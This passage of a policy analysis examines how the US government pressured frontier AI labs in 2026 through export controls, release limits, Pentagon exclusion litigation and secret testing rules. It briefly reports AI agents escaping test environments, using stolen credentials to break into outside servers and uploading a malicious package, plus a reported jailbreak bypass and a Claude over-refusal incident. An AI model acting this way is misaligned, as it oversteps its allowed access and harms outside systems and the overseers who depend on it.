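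*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a fuller account from unnamed officials. They said that Jassy contacted the White House on 11 June and that officials had the NSA look at Amazon's findings. The next day, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify a withdrawal. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that Jassy had been answering a request for feedback, but two sources told Fortune (2026) that he had raised the matter during a scheduled call about something else. These two accounts of Jassy's contact differ on whether officials were already looking for problems with the model.

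*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions another reported concern, unauthorised Chinese access to the model. The evidence about the jailbreak is more detailed, although it comes mainly from Anthropic. The company reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the reported technique gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. Officials might reply that one successful bypass suggests there are others, and that a model with unusual hacking abilities deserves more caution. Neither Lutnick's letter nor Kessler's testimony included the assessment an outsider would need to judge this.

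The legal basis is also disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nationals of every country. The essay also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it, since users receive only its replies, not its code or internal parameters. The department could answer that foreign competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough replies. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal authority plausible. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

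The department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In the letter lifting the controls, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

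Anthropic therefore got its models back on terms the government can reconsider, which in theory gives officials more influence than a permanent licence would. The reported commitments concern security, and none requires Anthropic to praise the administration or stop criticising it. But the company also promised to show government partners its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. Those reports describe misuse of its models, so they contain safety findings. Anthropic did not say officials could block publication, but seeing the reports early would give them time to object.

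### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder restriction two weeks after Anthropic. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Officials approved customers case by case, and the criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to making such a process the long-term default.

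CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited the June executive order as barring mandatory licensing, although the order says only that the new scheme does not authorise such licensing. Before the limited release, a source had told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

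Kessler made the pressure behind such requests fairly plain at the House hearing when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A lab that has seen what happened to Anthropic may treat a request as an order. Because the lab has formally agreed to the request, it has little to challenge in court, so r in the publication inequality, the share of a loss that courts would restore, is close to zero.

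### Whether politics affected the releases

Both episodes meet the first two conditions for patronage. All customers of Anthropic's newest models lost access to them for more than two weeks, and a few officials made the decision without published criteria or outside review. The question is whether those officials would have treated a politically friendlier lab differently.

Critics have reason to suspect political retaliation. CEPA, a think tank, notes that Anthropic was already in litigation with the administration, and that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every model has vulnerabilities that need patching, so the government could use the same reasoning to shut down any lab's product. An official could then single out a lab for criticizing the administration.

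The restriction on OpenAI is evidence against a purely political explanation. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and its president had given Trump's super PAC $25 million, yet it too had to delay a flagship model. The administration also tried to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily, and it lifted the controls once the company fixed the reported problem. The presence of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff and a political strategist, at the meeting before the directive is weak evidence of hostility, because Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that she had earlier helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

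The government still treated Anthropic much more harshly than OpenAI. Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI got a request and could keep serving approved customers. This may be partly because Anthropic had already released its model and would not withdraw it, whereas OpenAI agreed to wait before launching. Politics may also have made officials less patient with Anthropic. Security concerns probably explain why the government intervened, but the public evidence cannot show whether they explain the severity of the intervention.

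### Proposals for public ownership

A government that owns shares in a lab has another reason to care about what the lab publishes. The main American precedent is the 9.9 per cent stake the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In the summer of 2026, while the White House was still deciding on GPT-5.6, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other labs to offer similar stakes and presented the idea as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion at its May valuation.

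The government got its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor production, but Axios reports that a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress. The proposal therefore had no settled price, voting rights or rules about who would manage the shares, and those details would determine how much influence an official gained. The government would have little reason to favour one lab over another if a fund held non-voting shares in all of them, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a financial interest in that company's releases and a reason to prefer that the company keep bad news quiet.

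An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. This is one person's interpretation, but OpenAI had a motive, since the same government was restricting its newest product at the time. If officials had relaxed the restriction in return for shares, that alone would not count as patronage as defined here, because a transfer of shares is not political support. But officials would still have traded regulatory treatment for something of value, which could reduce the lab's independence in much the same way.

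### Routes of appeal

The ties differ most in what a lab can do about a decision it considers unfair. A contractor can usually claim money if the government breaks a contract, but it cannot easily force the government to keep buying. Many appeals under the export regulations go to the under secretary for export controls, who in this case was Kessler. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the statute under which companies normally challenge agencies in court. Companies can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

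| Tie | Value to a lab | Who decides | Formal criterion | Route of appeal | Sign that political conduct counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million | Pentagon officials | Current models, objectivity, any lawful use | Claim for money | NSPM-11 allows termination over a "pattern of conduct" |
| Civilian purchase | Low fees, future customers | Each agency | Truthful and neutral answers | Time to fix the problem, then a claim for money | Officials judge ideological neutrality |
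| Export licence for a model | Access to some or all customers | Commerce Department | Security risk from foreign users | The department itself, limited court review | Anthropic was already in litigation with the government |
| Limited release on request | Several weeks of wider sales | White House and Commerce officials | Unclear | Little to challenge | None on record |
| Public stake | Closer ties to government | Probably Congress | Not settled | Not settled | One investor saw a bid for favour |

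The UK government has used looser agreements, signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025 that cover the use of AI in public services and cooperation on safety research. The memoranda are not legally binding and do not oblige the government to buy anything, so a minister angry about a lab's finding would have little to take away under them. The risk is that a lab may hope for contracts later, and a general promise to cooperate contains few criteria for awarding them.

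### Political donations

Labs and their executives also make political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums for election spending but may not give money to candidates. Brockman's gift was about a quarter of the $102 million the group raised in the second half of 2025. He has also backed Leading the Future, a political network that opposes stricter AI laws, with $25 million.

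Brockman explained his political giving at the end of 2025 as support for policies that advance American innovation and for dialogue between government and the technology industry. OpenAI has said that it gave nothing itself. Federal contractors may not donate to super PACs, but their executives may give their own money. This legal distinction matters less to an official who wants to know whether a lab's leadership is friendly, because the donor's name and position are public.

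In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has set up super PACs to support candidates friendlier to the industry. Companies can spend this way to change the law for everybody rather than to buy a favour for themselves. The Decoder notes that the Trump administration wants to regulate AI federally instead of leaving it to individual states, which would benefit OpenAI whether or not its president had donated. Federal regulation would also benefit labs that gave nothing.

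The order of events therefore proves little about whether Brockman's donation helped OpenAI. He gave the money in 2025, and OpenAI reached its classified agreement with the Pentagon the following February. But the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic and needed another supplier, OpenAI had suitable models, and it was willing to accept the clause. Each of these could explain the agreement without the donation. OpenAI still faced some restrictions after the donation, since GPT-5.6 was delayed, but the delay might have been longer without it.

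## The court record of Anthropic's exclusion from US government work

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon made public many of the messages that officials wrote to the company while deciding whether to punish it. Outsiders rarely see such messages. After the company sued on 9 March 2026, the government had to file its administrative record, the documents behind its decision. Both sides added emails, draft contract terms and sworn statements. Judge Rita Lin summarised this material on 27 August in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

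The record has gaps. Officials compiled the administrative record, each side chose which statements to submit, and Lin doesn't describe any internal White House discussion of the decision. But people who lie in sworn statements risk prosecution, and where Lin calls a fact undisputed, the government could have contested it but didn't.

### From negotiation to exclusion

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the two reached an agreement in July 2025. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing those terms.

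In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. The company dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. From December to early March, he exchanged emails and draft language with Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose xAI shares senators have asked the inspector general to investigate. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

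Both sides argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed statement by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not describe the model as unsafe or insecure. But he said that unless Anthropic accepted the clause by 5pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Such a designation excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. He said he might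 instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential to national defence.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

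Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The law on contractors' speech

In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a teacher who had criticised his school board in a letter to a newspaper. It told judges to weigh a government employee's interest in speaking about public matters against the government's interest in running its services well. In *Umbehr*, the case of the Kansas trash hauler, the Court extended this balancing test to contractors.

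*O'Hare*, the towing case, concerned political support rather than criticism. In such cases, courts ask whether political affiliation is a reasonable requirement for the work. The closest thing to such a claim in the Anthropic record is an internal memo that a news site published on 4 March. In it, Amodei told employees that the government disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. This was his own explanation, and Lin based the decision on the company's speech.

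In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that a New York regulator had pushed insurers to cut ties with it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Lin cited the decision in rejecting the idea that a government can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. Hegseth's order to military contractors was an unusually open example of such pressure on third parties.

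The government wanted Lin to apply the *Pickering* balancing test, which would have given its security interests more weight. She refused because an unhappy customer can end its contract with a supplier but cannot normally forbid other companies to deal with that supplier. At the hearing, government counsel conceded that the test does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* anyway, because a ban covering every agency went far beyond the stated military risk.

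### Judge Lin's findings on retaliation

Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech. The government argued that refusing a contract term is a business decision. Lin replied that Anthropic had also explained its refusal in public, and that the company was discussing how far a government should use frontier AI, not just the terms of one deal. Her reasoning seems right, and the D.C. Circuit later agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy.

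Anthropic next had to show that the government's actions would discourage a person "of ordinary firmness" from speaking. The government did not dispute this. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

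These sums can replace the invented ones in the publication inequality. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic estimated that the penalty put at least ten times as much at risk. Anthropic had a reason to make the estimate large, and nobody could test it because Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The government pointed out that Anthropic had kept speaking freely and had gained in value, which Lin attributed to her injunction. Either way, Anthropic's conduct doesn't show that the penalty silenced it, but the legal test doesn't require that it did.

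Two outside briefs described the effect on others. In one, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". In the other, trade associations representing government contractors reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members feared that the government could do the same to them without prior findings. The associations' account of lost business is more concrete than the employees' warning about debate. Lin's summary of the briefs does not identify any withheld safety finding.

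Anthropic then had to prove that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. Lin relied on what the officials had said and written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the risk assessment, Michael objected that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought officials wanted to make an example of the company, because they had announced the punishment on social media before completing the required assessment.

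Michael's memo is strong evidence of a mixed motive, because it shows that speech mattered to him but also lists other reasons. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when it asked for "an approval role" in operations. He also complained that an executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Lin considered the press criticism the main reason, although Michael put the contract terms first.

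The burden now moved to the government, which had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Government lawyers asserted that the department would have assessed the same risk in that case. Lin gave several reasons for rejecting this:

- The two restrictions had been in force for two years without any recorded security concern.
- The private negotiations were respectful, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement had reached the press.
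- Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which is hard to explain if he thought Anthropic might sabotage military software.
- The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

Lin also relied on a court filing in which the government said it worried about tampering regardless of its contractual rights. She took this as an admission that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic punishment. That inference is weaker, because Hegseth's ultimatum implied that acceptance would have been enough.

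The threat to use the Defense Production Act is also less decisive evidence than it looks. Lin reasoned that a company cannot be both essential to national security and a threat to it, but a buyer may badly want a product and still distrust its maker. The threat mainly suggests that on 24 February Hegseth was choosing between ways to make Anthropic give in.

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on other grounds. The company had received no notice of the allegations and no chance to answer them before the government acted. The law Hegseth used against it, section 3252 of the defence code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. The department's own rules also required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. Lin rejected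 a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth both framed the dispute as one about who controls the armed forces. In a democracy, an elected president and Congress decide what the military may do, and courts enforce the limits. If every supplier could add its own rules, commanders would have to work within a patchwork of policies set by unelected executives, which voters could not change. As an example, Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that officials could phone the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on such a call.

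Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policies. He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that invoking national security must not end judicial review. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

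Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose does not stop a buyer from going elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The argument from democratic control would be stronger if the military had only one possible supplier, or if every frontier lab insisted on the same limits. Even then, it would support ending a contract or asking Congress for new powers, but it gives no obvious reason to stop the housing finance agency from using Claude. Democratic control also depends on Congress and voters knowing what the technology can do reliably, and they may learn less if labs fear punishment for telling them.

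The government's other main argument was about trust. Nobody can fully inspect a large language model, so its developer might train it to behave differently in a situation that the buyer's tests don't cover. The buyer therefore has to rely partly on the people who made the model, and has some reason to worry if they have strong moral objections to how the buyer may use it.

The evidence for this worry was weak. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut down or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. In his next statement, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed the risk that a future update might contain something harmful. The Pentagon tests each new model before deployment and decides when to install it. It gave Lin no evidence that this testing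 was inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

The government also cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The other incident was the executive's question about the military operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Both incidents might make a buyer more careful, but neither involved sabotage.

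At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. A cautious contractor could conclude that the government was keeping that option open, though the exchange does not show why Hegseth acted in February.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. That act is broader than the other law, section 3252, because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product.

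The appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," and two of the judges suggested that the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust might be enough to justify the decision.

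On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed it, but he saw "no causal connection between the two". The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract and tried to expand the relationship even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations continued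 after Amodei's January essay, and the department acted only when they broke down. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's insults but read Hegseth's post as attacking the company's refusal to accept the clause, and concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

Both courts relied heavily on timing. Katsas observed that Anthropic had not been punished during years of advocacy, and Lin noted the same about its years of usage restrictions. Then in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the last restrictions, and the disagreement became public. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal and a public criticism, and the punishment came a day later, so the timing doesn't establish whether the refusal or the criticism caused it.

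Two days before that statement, Hegseth had threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the clause, which supports Katsas. But by then the dispute had been in the news for weeks, which fits Lin's account. The courts' procedures also help explain the different results. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and therefore required the government to prove it would have acted anyway. Katsas found no causal link, so he did not have to require that proof.

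The cases also covered different actions. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also considered the much wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced online.

| Government action | Whom it restricted | Legal basis | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies | None given in the post | Lin found unlawful retaliation |
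| Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | All companies doing business with the military | None, as the government conceded | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers to Pentagon national security systems | 2011 law on sabotage by adversaries | Lin found it unlawful |
| Exclusion under the 2018 Act | The Pentagon and its contractors | 2018 law on supply chain security | D.C. Circuit upheld it |

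The government's lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's broadest wording. According to a legal update on Mondaq, they said in Lin's court that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software. These assurances reduced the practical reach of the section 3252 designation. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and a contractor who read it in February could not have known how the lawyers would later interpret it.

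Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation. Her dissent therefore doesn't count as a vote for or against the free-speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, but this is probably an error, since that view would support the majority.

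On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In August, a panel of the same court had found that the Pentagon should have given that kind of warning to Hesai, which it had labelled a Chinese military company. Lin relied on this decision in her own ruling.

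Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief for Anthropic, so it is not neutral, but its members include the kind of company that would be subject to the rule.

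The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, a lab in Anthropic's position can hope to recover its civilian business in court but may lose its military business for good. How much of its lost business a lab can recover in court therefore depends on which law an official uses to exclude it.

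### The orders against law firms

The Trump administration had used similar penalties a year earlier. In March and April 2025 the president issued executive orders against five large law firms. He directed agencies to review the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, limit the lawyers' access to federal buildings and ask government contractors to disclose any business with the firms. As with Anthropic, the threat to the firms' other clients was potentially more damaging to the firms than the loss of government work.

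Four of the firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, sued. Four federal trial judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, permanently blocked the orders, and the government appealed. The fifth firm, Paul Weiss, settled, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight more firms made deals before he issued any order against them. Together the nine promised about $940 million of free legal work for causes they and the White House both supported.

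Motive was easier to establish in the law firms' cases than in Anthropic's. Trump's order against Perkins Coie cited its work for Hillary Clinton, and his order against WilmerHale cited its employment of Robert Mueller, who had investigated Trump's 2016 campaign. Unlike Anthropic, the firms had no contract dispute with the government that could explain the penalties. This difference helps explain why judges disagreed about Anthropic's case.

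A count of punishments also misses the firms that settled without being punished. Trump issued five orders, but thirteen firms either fought him or made concessions. Eight settled early and never received an order, so they had none to challenge, and no judge examined why they gave in. Dal Bó and colleagues' model of reputation predicts this pattern, though the firms may have had other reasons to settle, such as separate federal inquiries into their diversity programmes.

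Two of the firms that sued later helped Anthropic. WilmerHale represented the company in the appeals court, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) shows, and Perkins Coie filed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) for several civil liberties groups. Winning in court may have made the firms more willing to oppose the government, or they may have sued because they were already willing.

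### Motive, and the limits of one case

The Pentagon would probably have stopped using Claude even if Anthropic had refused the clause in private, because officials had demanded the change before the public quarrel and had made the clause a general policy. Dropping Claude over the refusal would, on its own, be hard bargaining. Lawfare notes that the government does not need extraordinary powers to stop using a supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it make the switch.

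The ban on civilian agencies is much harder to explain by military needs. Trump extended it to bodies with no role in defence, and Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from private companies too. Both men attacked the company's politics as they did so. This is strong evidence of punishment, and it meets the test for patronage because officials denied the lab unrelated public work after a political conflict. The record is less clear about whether they were punishing the refusal or the publicity. That difference matters less for lab independence, which includes both, than for First Amendment law.

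The supply chain designations fall between these cases. Michael's memo and his friendly email make the security explanation doubtful, but the ultimatum suggests that Hegseth might also have designated a less outspoken company that refused the same clause. No such company appears in the record.

The court record also contains little evidence about other labs. It covers a company that refused in public, could afford to sue and had built its reputation on safety. If another lab had given way in a private meeting, there would have been no emails about it for the court to review. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns, but they may have had none or may have kept them quiet. Lin presumed that the public punishment was meant to be seen by AI companies and defence contractors, but she had no internal documents from a competitor that would show whether it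 changed its plans.

Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit case supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed one of the fifteen in their personal capacities, but no other frontier lab is listed under its own name. This is only weak evidence that the other labs became more cautious. They may have feared the government, but they may also have seen no reason to help a competitor, or left the matter to their trade associations, as large firms often do. What they went on to publish, refuse and criticise would be better evidence.

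## How labs with government ties have published, refused and criticised

Frontier labs kept publishing embarrassing safety findings in 2026, even as the US government gained more power over their products. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR released a detailed report in late August, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

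Anthropic had more to lose from such news, because the Commerce Department could still reimpose export controls on its models and the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled on its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The disclosures gave government lawyers new material for their argument that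 a buyer can't fully trust a large language model.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. The four companies had very different relationships with the administration, and all admitted what had happened. This counts against the idea that government ties stop labs from publishing any bad news. But the affected companies might have discovered the break-ins and disclosed them, and once OpenAI had come forward, the other labs would have looked worse if they had stayed quiet. British government testers reported a separate Claude incident themselves.

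The incidents also embarrassed the companies more than they did any official. Publishing findings that contradict the government is a harder test of independence. Anthropic published such a finding when it reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. OpenAI, Google and Meta had less reason to publish anything similar, because the government had not forced any of them to withdraw a model.

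Labs have also kept publishing system cards, which report a new model's test results and known risks. OpenAI issued one for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic issued one covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

Much less is known about models built only for governments. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. It said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and were less likely to refuse to work with classified material. The announcement included no test results, so outsiders couldn't check whether the models were also less likely to refuse other requests.

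### Who controls the results of government tests

Governments hold their own safety findings. CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none so that it can measure what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

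CAISI soon became less open. That month the Commerce Department removed the details of the three agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The evidence for the June order is a Wall Street Journal report that cites unnamed sources. Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, describes the order as a pause while officials carry out the president's executive order on AI security.

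Politics may also have affected CAISI's staffing. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months.

Despite the pause, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, cited the assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary. He also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

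In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute published joint test results for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The more recent CAISI reports that members of Congress cite are all about Chinese models. A government has a reason to publicise the faults of a foreign competitor's products, and may be reluctant to publicise those of its national champions. The US government could also have a security reason to withhold results on American models, if those models are better at hacking and a report would help attackers.

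Concern about the pause crossed party lines. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He understood the executive order to mean that the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text in the Federal Register is ambiguous, because it calls for sharing "as appropriate" and may let the director decide only which models the scheme covers. On either reading, the public has no right to the results. The order also provides for nondisclosure rules when labs give the government early access, but does not specify whether a lab may publish what government testers find.

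The detailed rules of this voluntary scheme are also secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished them, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right called for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

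On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records run to 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The nonprofit had asked, among other things, which "trusted partners" get early access to new models and what legal authority the scheme rests on. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Without seeing the rules, nobody outside the scheme can check whether officials apply them equally to friendly and unfriendly labs.

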